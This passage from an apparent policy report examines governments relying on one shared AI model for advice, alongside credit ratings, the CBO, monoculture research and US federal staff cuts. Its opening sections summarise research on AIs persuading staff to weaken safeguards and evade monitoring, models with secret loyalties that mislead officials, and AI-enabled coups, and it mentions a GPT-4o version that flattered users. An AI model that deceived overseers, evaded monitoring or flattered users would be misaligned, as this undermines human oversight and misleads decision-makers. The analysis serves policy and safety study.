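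Outside experts don't agree on the danger either. Levy and colleagues asked eight researchers to rank five scenarios in which an AI persuades somebody at an AI company to weaken its safeguards. Nearly every scenario came first on one researcher's list and last on another's. Researchers who gave low estimates stressed how hard it would be for the AI to evade monitoring for long, while those who gave high estimates tended to assume it had already done so. The survey didn't cover attempts to persuade ministers or their advisers, where monitoring is probably weaker.

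### Losing influence without a hidden aim

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people could lose control of their governments even if no model has aims of its own. States serve their citizens partly because of elections, but also because they need citizens to pay taxes, serve in the army and staff the bureaucracy. Officials use discretion when they apply the law, and soldiers can refuse an order. If AI does more of this work, the state needs people less and has less reason to look after them. The paper compares this to states that live on oil revenue and so can ignore their taxpayers.

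On this account, governments would adopt AI anyway because it is cheaper and because rival states are adopting it. Politicians might still make the decisions, but they would increasingly ask AI systems what laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. Each system could do exactly what its users asked, so a search for hidden goals would find nothing. The early results might look like success, with better public services and less corruption. Companies that profit from AI could also use the money to lobby for more AI, so economic and political changes would reinforce each other.

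*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from incentives and history and does not measure how far the process has gone. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of the paper and a similar one, observes that such accounts assume AI keeps progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. If progress stalled, or people kept doing the work that matters, much of the process would stop. An official who uses an AI tool to help write a submission still has a job, can still object and still pays taxes, so the argument is stronger where governments replace advisers with AI than where they give advisers AI tools.

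The Pentagon's break with Anthropic fits both views, since the department threw out a supplier it distrusted but became no less dependent on AI.

### A person behind the model

Some people who worry about AI and power are more concerned about human plotters. *AI-enabled coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The group might be the leaders of an AI company, a head of state or military officials. The paper's summary points out that even dictators need other people, including civil servants, to keep them in power, and those people can refuse. An AI workforce loyal to one leader would remove that obstacle.

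Davidson and colleagues also warn that AI could have secret loyalties, a larger-scale version of the tampering discussed in this section. A model secretly loyal to its developer's chief executive could give officials honest advice for years and then mislead them at a critical moment. They recommend that AI companies audit their systems for secret loyalties and that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. Marks and colleagues' experiment with a hidden objective suggests that an audit would need deep access to the model.

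The coup scenario involves AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. Distorting advice seems a more immediate danger because it requires no new technology and no conspiracy inside an AI company. A prime minister who controlled the system prompt of a shared tool could make it play down objections to his policies in the briefings his ministers read.

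LessWrong commenters on *AI-enabled coups* disagree about how such a coup relates to the danger from misaligned AI. One argues that an AI that took over a country and handed it to the person who gave the order would be evidence that developers had succeeded in making AI do what people want. Another answers that a plotter would have to trust the AI to seize power and could not easily use people to control it, so attempting such a coup would make it very easy for a misaligned model to take power for itself.

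## Whether a shared model differs from older shared sources

Long before they had AI, officials read the same newspapers, hired the same consultancies and used the same official forecasts, and a mistake in any of these could reach many departments at once. If a shared model is just another shared source, governments have long experience of the risk.

### Six features compared

The table describes how each source usually works, and there are exceptions to most of the entries.

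| Source | Can others see the content? | Tailored to the user? | Answers back? | Stages of a decision it enters | Can it change without notice? | Who answers for mistakes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Newspapers and wire services | Yes | No | No | Mostly noticing a problem | Rarely; corrections are public | Editor and publisher |
| Daily intelligence briefing | Only cleared readers | Partly | Yes, through the briefer | Facts and forecasts | Sometimes | Agency heads |
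| Consultancy | Usually only the client | Yes | Yes | Several | Yes, if staff or methods change | The firm, under its contract |
| Credit rating | Yes | No | No | Judging risk | No; new ratings are public | The agency, in theory |
| Official forecast | Yes | No | To some extent | Costs and forecasts | No; revisions are public | A named director |
| Shared model | Usually only the user | Yes | Yes | Nearly all | Yes in an app; no for a fixed copy | Usually the official who used it |

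Of the older shared sources, a consultancy is most like a shared model. Its advice is private, its staff answer questions, and one firm may work for several departments at once. But those departments usually get different teams, and the firm's name is on the report. Consultants are also too expensive for small decisions, whereas an official can ask a model about anything.

People can quickly correct a source that everyone can see. In April 2013 hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and posted that explosions at the White House had injured the president. US share prices fell sharply but recovered within minutes, because journalists and the White House saw the post and denied it. If an AI model gave an official a false answer, nobody outside the department would see it.

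Officials could publish the answers a model gives them. *LLMs in Interpreting Legal Documents* (Corbo, 2026) describes an American judge, Kevin Newsom, who asked ChatGPT for the ordinary meaning of "landscaping" in an insurance case and disclosed both his questions and its answers. Newsom pointed out that judges rarely explain why they chose one dictionary definition over another, so relying on a dictionary was less transparent than it looked. But when he asked about "toboggan", ChatGPT described only a sled, while the Merriam-Webster dictionary also lists a regional use of the word for a stocking cap. Someone using the model has to know to ask for other meanings that a dictionary shows on the same page.

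### Credit ratings before 2008

The most damaging precedent for a shared error is the credit rating, a grade for how likely a borrower is to repay. Before the 2008 financial crisis, Wall Street firms bundled home loans into securities and paid agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's to rate them. Investors often relied heavily on the ratings because the securities were so complex, according to a 2011 US Senate subcommittee report, *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis*. The two agencies each rated more than 10,000 mortgage securities in 2006 and 2007, and by 2010 they had cut many of the ratings from AAA, the highest grade, to junk.

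The US government's Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission concluded that major firms and investors had "blindly relied" on the rating agencies. Citigroup's chief executive told the commission that a huge holding of highly rated mortgage securities would "not in any way have excited my attention". Regulators trusted the ratings too. Brookings' *Credit Rating Agencies in the Crosshairs* quotes Mary Schapiro, then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), admitting that many regulators, including her own agency, had wrongly assumed that AAA securities would remain easy to sell.

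The Commission also found that policymakers "thought risk had been diversified when, in fact, it had been concentrated". It largely blamed a lack of transparency in key markets, but a minister would make a similar mistake by treating agreement among three departments as independent advice, unaware that they had asked the same model.

Making a shared source public does not by itself prevent shared errors. Credit ratings were public, but many institutions bought AAA-rated securities without examining them. A government that published a model's recommendations without the evidence behind them could have the same problem.

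Public corrections can also do damage. In the first two weeks of July 2007, the rating agencies gave investment-grade ratings to more than 2,000 mortgage bonds and related securities, according to the Center for Public Integrity. On 10 July, Moody's downgraded $5.2 billion of mortgage bonds, and S&P put another $7.35 billion on watch. The Senate subcommittee found that mass downgrades "precipitated the collapse" of the markets for these securities, HousingWire reported. If an AI vendor quietly corrected its model's figure for how long the foot-and-mouth virus survives in meat, it would cause no panic, but the minister might never learn that last month's import ban relied on the old figure.

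Few people had the power or the motive to check the credit ratings. *Wall Street and the Financial Crisis* reports that the law barred the SEC from overseeing the rating agencies' methods, while other rules required banks, pension funds and others to hold highly rated assets. It also quotes a disclaimer telling users not to rely on any rating when making investment decisions. Officials are freer than those investors were, because no comparable law makes a minister follow a model's advice. However, some Pentagon managers already require staff to use a model.

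The comparison is weaker on motives, because the firms that sold the securities paid for the ratings, whereas governments buy models for their own use. Senator Carl Levin said in a Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee statement that the rating agencies let Wall Street influence their analysis "for the money". The three largest doubled their yearly revenue between 2002 and 2007, to over $6 billion. A closer parallel would be a model advising a government agency on whether to renew its contract with the model's vendor. People also disagree about how much the ratings contributed to the financial crisis. Rusch, in *Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission Issues Final Report*, notes that the Commission's majority called the rating agencies' failures "essential cogs in the wheel of financial destruction", while four members filed dissenting views.

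### The Congressional Budget Office

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO) is the strongest case for a trusted common source. Congress created it in 1974 so that legislators would not have to depend on the president's budget figures. It estimates what bills would cost and forecasts the economy, and members of both parties use the same published numbers.

Some Congressional Budget Office (CBO) estimates have been badly wrong. In March 2010 CBO projected that 21 million people would have insurance through the Affordable Care Act's new marketplaces in 2016, and the actual number was about half that. But the projection was public, so critics could compare it with enrolment and ask CBO to explain the gap. CBO also publishes reviews of its own forecasting record, and the White House and private forecasters produce rival figures.

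A shared number can be useful even when it is wrong. Congress's budget rules require one official estimate for each bill. If the Congressional Budget Office overstates economic growth by the same amount when it estimates the cost of two bills, the comparison between them may still be fair. The agriculture minister can't rely on a wrong number in this way, because the case for the ban depends on how long the virus actually survives.

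The Congressional Budget Office is trusted partly because it gives everyone the same figures, does not recommend policies, and has a director who testifies before Congress. A shared model does not have these restrictions. A government could imitate some of them by publishing its model's answers to a standard set of questions, but this would not reveal the answers officials received to other questions they asked in private.

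### How a better source can lead to worse decisions

CBO's users have little choice about sharing it, but people can also come to share a source because it is better than their own. Kleinberg and Raghavan show how this can leave all of them worse off. In their model, two firms each hire one person from the same group of candidates. Each firm can use its own interviewer or a more accurate algorithm, but if both use the algorithm, they get the same ranking. The firms hire in random order, and each takes the highest-ranked candidate still available.

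To illustrate the model with invented numbers, suppose there are three candidates, one outstanding and two equally ordinary. A human interviewer ranks the outstanding candidate first 60% of the time, second 20% of the time and last 20% of the time. The algorithm ranks that candidate first 70% of the time, second 15% of the time and last 15% of the time.

If both firms use the algorithm, they miss her only when it ranks her last, which is 15% of the time. If they use their own interviewers, the first firm misses her 40% of the time. When that happens, the second firm hires her if its interviewer ranks her first (60%), or ranks her second behind the person the first firm just hired (10%), so it misses her 30% of the time. The chance that both firms miss her is 30% of 40%, or 12%, so they do better without the algorithm.

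But neither firm has a reason to keep its interviewer. The table shows one firm's chance of hiring the outstanding candidate:

| This firm uses | Rival uses its interviewer | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Its own interviewer | 44% | 40.5% |
| The algorithm | 50.5% | 42.5% |

The algorithm gives each firm a better chance whatever its rival does, so both adopt it, yet each one's chance falls from 44% to 42.5%. Kleinberg and Raghavan compare this to Braess' paradox, in which a new road can slow everyone's journey.

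The losses in their examples are also small. In one case with three candidates, sharing the algorithm reduced the total value of the people hired by about 4%. In another, with three firms and four candidates, each firm's average result fell from about 0.552 to 0.551. The problem arises when the algorithm is only moderately better than people, because a nearly perfect algorithm helps everyone even if they all share it. Under one standard model of ranking errors, sharing makes no difference, and under another, a firm can sometimes do better by using the same ranking as its rival.

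Kleinberg, Sinanaj and Tardos (2026) prove in *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* that the damage has a limit. (This is Robert Kleinberg. Raghavan's co-author is Jon Kleinberg.) When every firm chooses its own source of advice, the people hired are worth at least half as much as under the best possible arrangement. Roughly, the proof concerns the people firms would hire under that arrangement. If the firms' own choices already lead rivals to hire people worth half the total, that half is not lost. Otherwise, the firms could get at least half by switching advisers, so a stable outcome must already give them that much.

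The guarantee assumes that the advice is more likely to rank any two candidates correctly than incorrectly. If there is no limit on how badly the advice can violate that condition, there is no limit on the loss. Advice with ordinary errors might often meet the condition, but advice from a tampered model that consistently ranked bad options above good ones would not.

Something similar can happen when three departments contribute to one decision. In the original import ban example, each department was right 80% of the time, but because their errors were unrelated, the majority was right about 90% of the time. If all three relied on a shared model that was right 85% of the time, each department's advice would improve, but the minister's decision would be right less often.

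### Three objections to monoculture

Raghavan has since argued that critics exaggerate the danger. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) answer objections about exclusion, agency and information. They focus on hiring, discuss lending briefly, and leave fields such as medicine and criminal justice to future work.

The exclusion objection is that if all employers use the same algorithm, a candidate rejected by one will be rejected by all of them. Hedden and Raghavan reply that with a fixed number of jobs, employers will hire the same number of people whether or not they share an algorithm, because the runner-up at one firm can get the job at the next. They make a similar point about lending, where the amount of money available is also roughly fixed.

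Their reply would also work for a government fund with a fixed number of grants, but it does not apply to policy options, because all three departments can recommend an import ban and fail to mention vaccinating the national herd. Hedden and Raghavan recognise this difference in their example of film awards. Every jury can choose the same actor, so a shared ranking would probably exclude more people, but they expect award shows to try to differ to keep their audiences. Departments also sometimes have a motive to disagree, especially about money, but little reason to disagree about how long a virus survives.

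The agency objection is that a single algorithm might prevent rejected applicants from improving their chances elsewhere, and might also give everyone one target to game. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good algorithm would take account of new qualifications, and that a variety of algorithms favours people who can afford to apply to many places. They accept that a single test can be easier to game, but point out that applicants can also game one firm among many. Averaging several algorithms into one would make gaming harder.

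The worry about applicants has little bearing on advice to ministers, but the worry about gaming is relevant. Meat exporters who opposed the ban would normally have to persuade several groups of officials. If those officials shared a model, the exporters could instead publish web pages designed to influence its answers. Averaging several models would help only if the pages did not influence most of them.

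Hedden and Raghavan take the information objection most seriously. In their simulations of hiring from 1,000 candidates, firms with separate estimates chose better people than firms that shared one equally accurate estimate. But firms that shared the average of all the separate estimates did best. Hedden and Raghavan also argue that people's errors are already correlated, and that a firm can profit by finding good candidates whom a shared algorithm has overlooked.

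Averaging helps only if there are separate estimates. A frontier model has learned from many people's writing, but not from what a government vet saw on a farm yesterday. Hedden and Raghavan themselves doubt that averaging would always be practical, because asking every hiring manager for an opinion could defeat the purpose of using an algorithm. The profit motive is also weaker in government. An official who finds the missing option may improve the decision but doesn't keep the gains, and may annoy colleagues who have already agreed.

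Shared advice can also stop people from discovering which option works best. Suppose many regions must choose between culling infected herds and vaccinating them. Vaccination is better, but the first few attempts go badly. If every region follows one model that recommends whatever has worked best so far, they may all give up on vaccination and never learn that it was better. If the regions have separate advisers with separate records, at least one region is more likely to keep vaccinating.

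Hedden and Raghavan prove a version of this for a choice between two options. Over a long enough period, separate groups are more likely to identify the better option than one group that shares all its information. The theorem assumes that any number of people can choose the same option. Where this is true, Hedden and Raghavan say, it gives "a strong reason to favor polyculture", meaning the use of different algorithms. Hiring does not fit the assumption well, because firms that lose their first choice have to try somebody else. Policy fits better, since one region's choice to vaccinate need not stop another from doing the same. However, research they cite suggests that a little variety in people's choices can be enough for everyone to learn, so a few regions that ignored the model might prevent the problem.

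### Equal treatment and finding mistakes

Variety is bad when people with the same claim get different results, as in the Miami asylum cases. A shared model could make their treatment more equal. Hedden and Raghavan add that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to find and correct, because the results depend directly on one ranking.

If the model misreads the rules, every applicant in the same position suffers the same injustice. They would need a way to appeal to someone who does not rely on that model. Corbo raises a similar concern about courts, where a shared misreading could become precedent, but offers no data on how often this happens.

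Varied advice is more useful when officials are deciding what a rule should be, or whether a claim is true. The dissenting specialists in the Iraq estimate were valuable because they judged the aluminium tubes differently. A government could reasonably use one model to apply a settled benefits rule and still want separate advisers when it writes the rule.

### Differences of degree and of kind

There is a strong case that a shared model is not a new kind of source. Credit ratings spread an error through the world's financial system, and the Commission blamed the crisis on people, not on "computer models gone haywire". Every feature of a shared model listed in the table has some precedent. Consultants give private, tailored advice and can take part in most stages of a decision, and rating agencies told users not to rely on their ratings. Human advisers often went to the same universities and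 read the same newspapers. A model even has advantages over these sources. An official can ask it to argue the opposite case, keep a complete record of its answers, and put the same question to another model within seconds. On this view, governments need to check their sources more carefully, as they always have.

That argument is right that shared error is an old problem. It also shows that several differences are only of degree. A model is cheaper than a consultant and is used at more stages of a decision, and a change to it can affect far more people at once. The rating agencies also left users to bear much of the risk, so weak accountability is not unique to models.

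Large differences of degree can still matter. Reviewers can use the same model that wrote a briefing at every stage of checking it, whereas newspapers and credit ratings aren't used in every review of their own mistakes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a briefing leaves out an important option and four later reviewers each have an independent 30% chance of noticing. The omission would go unnoticed about 24% of the time. If all four used the model that wrote the briefing, and each had only a 5% chance of noticing, it would go unnoticed about 81% of the time.

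A shared model differs in kind from older shared sources because it gives each user tailored advice from a common source. A newspaper gives everyone the same article, so readers can recognise that they got an idea from the same place. Human advisers fit their answers to the person asking, but no single adviser can privately brief everyone in government. A model can give three departments briefings that differ in wording and argument but depend on the same mistake. Lobbyists also change their arguments for different ministries, but officials usually know whom a lobbyist works for.

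Much of this difference depends on secrecy, which governments can reduce. If every briefing named the model that helped write it and included the questions officials asked, the minister could see that three recommendations had a common source. But the minister still would not see an option that the model had left out of all three.

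## Human advisers as a check, and the staff governments have cut

If a shared model leaves vaccination out of all three briefings on the import ban, a veterinary official who has worked through an outbreak can add it. But that official has to see a briefing and be willing to contradict it. Since January 2025 the US government has lost many of the people who could do this, and it has made some of those who remain easier to fire.

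### What advisers do besides supplying information

Scholars of public administration call the ideal "neutral competence". In 1956 the American political scientist Herbert Kaufman described it as doing the government's work expertly and by objective standards, regardless of party or personal loyalties. Hugh Heclo, writing in 1975, distinguished it from obedience and called it "loyalty that argues back". On this view, career officials tell whoever is in office what they honestly think, help carry out the decision even if they lost the argument, and do the same for the next government.

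Some of what human advisers know is never written down. For example, the agriculture ministry's chief vet might telephone her counterpart in the neighbouring country, who admits that an outbreak is larger than his government has announced. He would not have put that in writing, so no AI model could have read it.

Officials also remember earlier failures, for as long as they stay. Britain had large foot-and-mouth epidemics in 1967 and 2001, and any official who worked on both was at least in their fifties by the second. An inquiry into the first reported in 1969, and a model could now search its report in seconds. But if officials later dropped one of the recommendations, the model could not give their reasons unless somebody had written them down.

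An adviser can also make an objection awkward to ignore. The permanent secretary, the most senior official in a British department, answers personally to Parliament for how the department spends its money. If a minister insists on a compensation scheme that the permanent secretary considers poor value, they can ask for a written order, called a ministerial direction, which the government normally publishes. Since 1971, American diplomats have been able to send disagreements straight to the State Department's leaders through a "dissent channel".

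If that fails, advisers can refuse, resign, testify or tell someone outside government. Elizabeth Wilmshurst, deputy legal adviser at the British Foreign Office, resigned in March 2003 because she believed that invading Iraq without a new United Nations resolution would be illegal. Her resignation did not stop the invasion, but because she had given up her job over the objection, it was hard to dismiss as a formality when she gave evidence to a public inquiry seven years later.

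John Halligan, another scholar of public administration, argued in 1995 for studying all of a government's advisers together as a "policy advisory system". He sorted them by whether they are inside the civil service, elsewhere in government or outside it, and by how much control the government has over them. A shared AI model does not fit neatly into this scheme. The vendor is outside government, but a minister's officials, her special adviser and the think tank she consults for a second opinion may all use its product. Their advice would then come partly from the same source.

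### What a model could take over

| Function | What a model could contribute | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| Summarising evidence and listing options | Most of the drafting | Noticing what is missing |
| Remembering past failures | A search of old files | Recording what went wrong, and why |
| Private knowledge | Only what somebody has written down | Earning a source's trust |
| Objecting on the record | A list of objections attached to every draft | Standing by one that the minister dislikes |
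| Refusing | Blocking some requests | Judging that an order is unlawful and answering for that judgement |
| Resigning | Nothing | All of it |
| Testifying | A log of questions and answers | Answering questions under oath |
| Alerting outsiders | An automatic notice to an auditor | Deciding to go outside the chain of command |

Models already do the first job, and whether they can do several of the others depends on how the tools are designed. For example, a department could have its tool attach the best case against each recommendation and stop the author from deleting it. This would cost little, and the tool would be as thorough on the hundredth paper as on the first.

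A person's objection is informative partly because people object selectively. An official who fights every proposal soon loses the minister's attention, so most save their strongest protests for serious cases. A tool that objects to everything doesn't show the minister which cases are serious. Whoever controls the system prompt can also switch off the tool's objections without anyone having to resign.

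Refusal has the same weakness. A model may decline a request, but it has no legal duty to do so. A determined customer can also buy another model, as the Pentagon did when Anthropic would not drop its last two restrictions. The government can replace an official too, but the official can tell a court or legislature what happened.

### How human advice fails

Human advisers often fall well short of this ideal. An official who wants promotion may tell the minister what she wants to hear. In 1972 the psychologist Irving Janis popularised the term "groupthink" with his study of groups such as President Kennedy's advisers, who kept their doubts to themselves before the failed Bay of Pigs invasion of Cuba in 1961. Departments also have their own interests. An agriculture ministry close to its farmers might favour a ban on foreign meat even if the disease risk were small.

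Human advice can also be slow. Consulting other ministries in writing may take days, which is too long for a decision on the import ban. A model answers in seconds, and its advice isn't biased by career ambition or pressure from farmers. But it can still tell users what they want to hear. The version of GPT-4o that flattered its users gave much the same advice as an ambitious official would have given.

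### Federal departures and hiring since January 2025

Scott Kupor directs the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the US government's human resources department. In November 2025 he wrote that the government had hired roughly 68,000 people that year while about 317,000 had left, according to IT Brew's *The federal government keeps making AI partnerships. Now what?*

His later breakdown of the departures included 24,000 involuntary separations, 21,000 early retirements and buyouts, and 129,000 cases of what OPM called routine attrition, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal Workforce’s Toll After a Year of DOGE and Trump* (2025). The remaining departures, about 143,000, are close to the 141,084 people OPM now lists as having taken the Deferred Resignation Program. Employees in that programme agreed to leave, mostly by the end of September 2025, and received full pay without working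 until they left.

OPM said more than 90% of the year's departures were through voluntary programmes or natural attrition. Axios' *Charted* (2026) says few people were technically fired but most were "pushed out". Someone who resigned because a layoff seemed likely could fit both descriptions.

Later counts differ from Kupor's, partly because they cover different groups of employees:

| Count | Whom it covers | Left in 2025 | Joined in 2025 |
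|---|---|---|---|
| Kupor | Federal employees, before the year ended | About 317,000 | About 68,000 |
| Pew Research Center | Federal workers | 348,219 | 116,912 |
| Haddad | Permanent employees only | About 317,000 | About 81,000 |

OPM's *Workforce Changes* shows a total loss of 258,108 federal employees between 20 January 2025 and September 2026, although some Defense Department records are incomplete. Most of the loss came in the first year. Pew Research Center's *Federal workforce shrank 10% in Trump’s first year back in office* (2026) puts the net loss for that year at nearly 238,000 people. In *The Federal Government Has Hired One Food Inspector This Year* (2026), the data analyst Abigail Haddad finds that people left at about the usual rate between January and August 2026, but hiring was still about a quarter below normal, so the permanent workforce shrank by another 20,000 or so.

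The cuts fell hardest on newcomers. The share of federal workers with less than two years' experience dropped from 16.2% to 10.3% in 2025, according to Pew Research Center. Few of them were advising senior officials yet, but in ten years some would have become experienced enough to spot a wrong figure.

### Cuts to advisory and analytic posts

Most of the people in these totals do not advise on policy. They include nurses, tax examiners and staff who answer telephones, and OPM does not publish a separate count of advisers. Management analysts, who study how programmes work and recommend changes, are among the closer occupations. Haddad found that the Department of Health and Human Services lost about 35% of its management analysts in 2025, mostly through layoffs and retirements. Government lawyers, who tell officials whether a proposal is legal, are quitting at nearly twice the highest rate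 recorded before 2025.

The clearest reductions are in intelligence and diplomacy. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) had about 2,000 staff in January 2025 and about 1,300 by mid-June 2026, according to The Spokesman-Review's *U.S. intelligence agency quietly cut about 200 jobs since June 1*. By July it was little more than half its original size. *Pulte announces 30% ODNI staff reduction hours before Clayton vote* (DiMolfetta, 2026) then reported a fifth round of terminations under the acting director, Bill Pulte. Tom Cotton, the Republican chair of the Senate Intelligence Committee, has proposed capping ODNI's staff at 650.

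Many of those who left ODNI in the summer of 2026 were on loan from the CIA and other agencies and went back to them, so the government still has their knowledge. But ODNI has fewer people to compare the agencies' assessments, and a mistake shared by several agencies would be easiest to see in that comparison.

ODNI's National Intelligence Council does much of this comparing and writes assessments for all the agencies together. A 2025 reorganisation was supposed to move work into the council from three specialist centres, including the one on foreign influence operations, according to MeriTalk's *Acting DNI Pulte Says ODNI Completes 4th Round of Layoffs*. Within a year about 20 people had left the council, some against their will. Those who left included the senior officers who oversaw analysis of Russia, China and Europe. The cuts largely spared the National Counterterrorism Center.

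The State Department's Senior Foreign Service, whose members are the diplomatic equivalent of generals, shrank from about 1,200 people in January 2025 to 725 in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Shrinking of diplomatic ranks has weakened U.S. overseas influence, report says*. The department laid off 1,107 civil servants and 246 Foreign Service officers in July 2025, and many more left on their own. Hansler (2026), in *As global crises multiply, scores of US diplomats say they have been forced out*, reports the diplomats' professional association's estimate that roughly 2,000 Foreign Service officers left that year. Former officials told her that career diplomats had no promotions left to compete for, in a system that forces out people who are not promoted.

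The State Department's Middle East bureau lost more than 80 staff and merged its Iran office into its Iraq office before the war with Iran began in February 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times article *State Department has cut jobs with deep expertise in Middle East* (2026). That figure comes from a dismissed employee who surveyed colleagues, but the department did not dispute it. None of these counts gives a separate figure for the department's intelligence bureau, which dissented from the 2002 intelligence estimate on Iraq.

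Staff who remain in the department say that leaders ignore their analysis and recommendations, which the department denies. If the staff are right, these advisers were a weak check even before the cuts, because leaders could ignore them. President Trump has also dismissed intelligence analysis of how Iran would probably react to an attack.

Other sources of advice shrank during 2025. In May the White House put on leave dozens of National Security Council staff, whose job is to bring together advice from the foreign, defence and intelligence agencies. In July the Environmental Protection Agency announced that it would close its main research office. The administration also abolished an advisory committee of outside economists who reviewed official statistics. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., dismissed all 17 members of the committee that advises on vaccines and appointed replacements,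 so the committee's advice could change more than its headcount would suggest.

Britain's policy profession, the civil servants who develop and advise on policy, had grown considerably after the 2016 Brexit referendum. In March 2025 Rachel Reeves, then chancellor, announced a plan to cut the civil service's administrative costs by 15% by the end of the decade and said that about 10,000 jobs could go. Administrative budgets pay for policy advice as well as human resources and communications, so departments could meet the target with or without cutting advisers, and the total saving will not show which they chose.

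### Job protection and candour

On 3 June 2026 President Trump signed an order moving about 8,000 career employees into a new category called Schedule Policy/Career. According to McKenzie's *Trump Moves 8,000 Feds into Schedule Policy/Career Roles* (2026), they can no longer appeal a suspension, demotion or firing to the independent Merit Systems Protection Board.

In *Inside the Implementation of Schedule Policy/Career* (Bednar, 2026), the law professor Nicholas Bednar counts more than 4,800 positions in the order's appendix, 97% of them at or above the top grade of the main federal pay scale. The Office of Management and Budget, which reviews agencies' spending for the president, moved 137 positions in a workforce of 518. The Agriculture Department moved 81 in a workforce of over 74,000. The list includes epidemiologists and physicians at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention.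 It also includes lawyers who decide whether an agency's actions are legal, as the Partnership for Public Service notes in *Schedule Policy/Career extends beyond policy roles*.

The administration argues that voters elect a president to carry out a programme, and that officials who influence policy should not be almost impossible to remove. The political scientist Terry Moe argued in 1985 that presidents naturally want "responsive competence", meaning expert help from people who share their aims. An adviser who is often wrong and cannot be dismissed is also a weak check on anyone. The White House order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, says that only about two-fifths of federal supervisors think they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter think they could remove a seriously poor performer.

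The Contrarian's *The Trump Administration's March to the Spoils System*, however, predicts that officials will be less willing to present inconvenient facts. It also objects to a proposed non-disclosure agreement that would bind federal employees for five years after they leave and could discourage them from alerting outsiders.

The dispute is over who decides what counts as honest advice. According to the Washington Examiner's *Unions condemn Trump order making federal workers 'at-will' employees*, the White House lists "subversion of presidential directives" among the grounds for removal in a fact sheet and promises that political affiliation will play no part. Suppose a budget official argues for a week that the import ban will cost far more than the minister has said. She might be doing her job well or obstructing a decision, and the people she argued with would judge which. Kupor (2026),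 in *Executive Order Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service*, offers agencies a template for a grievance process, but an agency's own process protects employees less than an appeal to an independent board.

The effect on candour could matter as much as the loss of staff. In the earlier example, four reviewers each had an independent 30% chance of noticing that a briefing left out an important option. The table adds a second invented number, the chance that a reviewer who notices will speak up.

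| Reviewers | Chance of speaking up | Chance that nobody raises the omission |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 28% |
| 4 | 50% | 52% |
| 2 | 90% | 53% |

Frightening all four reviewers does about as much harm here as dismissing two of them, but the harm would not appear in any staffing figure. No study has yet measured whether the order has made officials less candid.

Even before the order, some senior officials lost their jobs after unwelcome findings. In May 2025 the director of national intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, removed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council, weeks after the council had contradicted the administration's claim that Venezuela's government was directing a criminal gang. Gabbard's office said she was ending the politicisation of intelligence. That August Trump fired the commissioner of labor statistics, Erika McEntarfer, hours after her agency published weak employment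 figures. McEntarfer was a presidential appointee, so ordinary civil service protections would not have saved her job, but her firing may have led career statisticians to worry about their own.

The new category may grow. OPM originally estimated that it would cover 50,000 positions, but in June a senior official said there were no plans to add to the 8,000 employees for now, according to MeriTalk. By August the State Department was looking for more posts to convert (*State Department expands push to reclassify employees as at-will workers*, Heckman, 2026). Bednar suspects the administration began with senior staff because they give it the best chance of winning the pending lawsuits, and that it will then expand the category.

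Courts have set some limits on firing career staff. In October, Judge Jesse Furman ruled against the administration's "Article II" firings, which relied on the president's constitutional powers instead of the civil service law (Wagner, *Judge*, 2026). The ruling does not settle whether Schedule Policy/Career is legal.

### Whether AI caused the cuts

The timing suggests that AI did not cause most of the American cuts. OPM made its first resignation offer in January 2025, and the State Department's layoffs came in July. GSA announced the $1 price for ChatGPT in August, and the Pentagon opened GenAI.mil in December. Some agencies already had chatbots, so a few managers may have had AI in mind. But most people who took the resignation offer had agreed to leave before the cheap government-wide deals existed.

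Officials also gave other reasons for the cuts. Gabbard called her office "bloated and inefficient" and accused the intelligence agencies of politicisation, according to TRT World's *Gabbard mass culls US intel office workforce by 40%*. Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, said his department was closing bureaus and no longer needed the positions in them (TRT World's *Will the State Department's loss of seasoned diplomats diminish America's global sway?*). Kupor and the White House spoke of a smaller and more accountable government.

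The hiring figures fit those explanations better than they fit automation. A language model cannot inspect a carcass, yet the federal government hired only one food inspector between January and August 2026, when it would normally have hired nearly 300. The Treasury made about 200 permanent hires in a period when it usually makes more than 6,000, and 821 of the 822 tax examiners it hired were temporary or on fixed terms. An agency might choose short contracts because it expects software to take over the work, but it might equally be unsure of its budget.

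There is some evidence on the other side. The Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting group that Elon Musk led, saw AI as a way to save money, according to IT Brew. GSA's leaders reportedly considered using AI agents to write government software, which would replace programmers rather than the people who advise ministers. The link to advice would be most direct in the intelligence agencies, but the CIA's deputy director has said that its tools will not do analysts' thinking for them.

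British ministers linked AI to staff cuts more openly. In March 2025 the prime minister, Keir Starmer, set out a rule that nobody should spend substantial time on a task that digital tools or AI could do better, faster and to the same standard. Reeves announced her cuts less than two weeks later. The rule could apply to drafting a submission, but it is not evidence that any department removed a policy adviser because a model could do the work.

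AI could still affect hiring after the cuts. A manager who has lost two analysts may decide not to replace them after finding that a model can produce the drafts they used to write. While the government is hiring fewer people overall, its Tech Force programme is meant to bring in 1,000 engineers and other technical staff to introduce AI in agencies, according to UA.News' *US federal government workforce falls to lowest level since 1965*.

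Researchers could test whether AI is replacing analysts by comparing agencies that lost similar shares of their analysts in 2025. If it is, the agencies that use AI most should have refilled the fewest posts. OPM publishes staffing by agency and occupation, and token bills should show how much each agency uses a model. Agencies might also turn to AI because they cannot hire, so researchers would need to know whether the AI use or the unfilled posts came first.

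A minister who has fewer independent advisers and uses a shared model is exposed to the same mistake whatever the reason for the cuts. But the remedy depends on the reason. If advisers were cut for political or budgetary reasons, withdrawing the model would not bring them back.

### What the government lost

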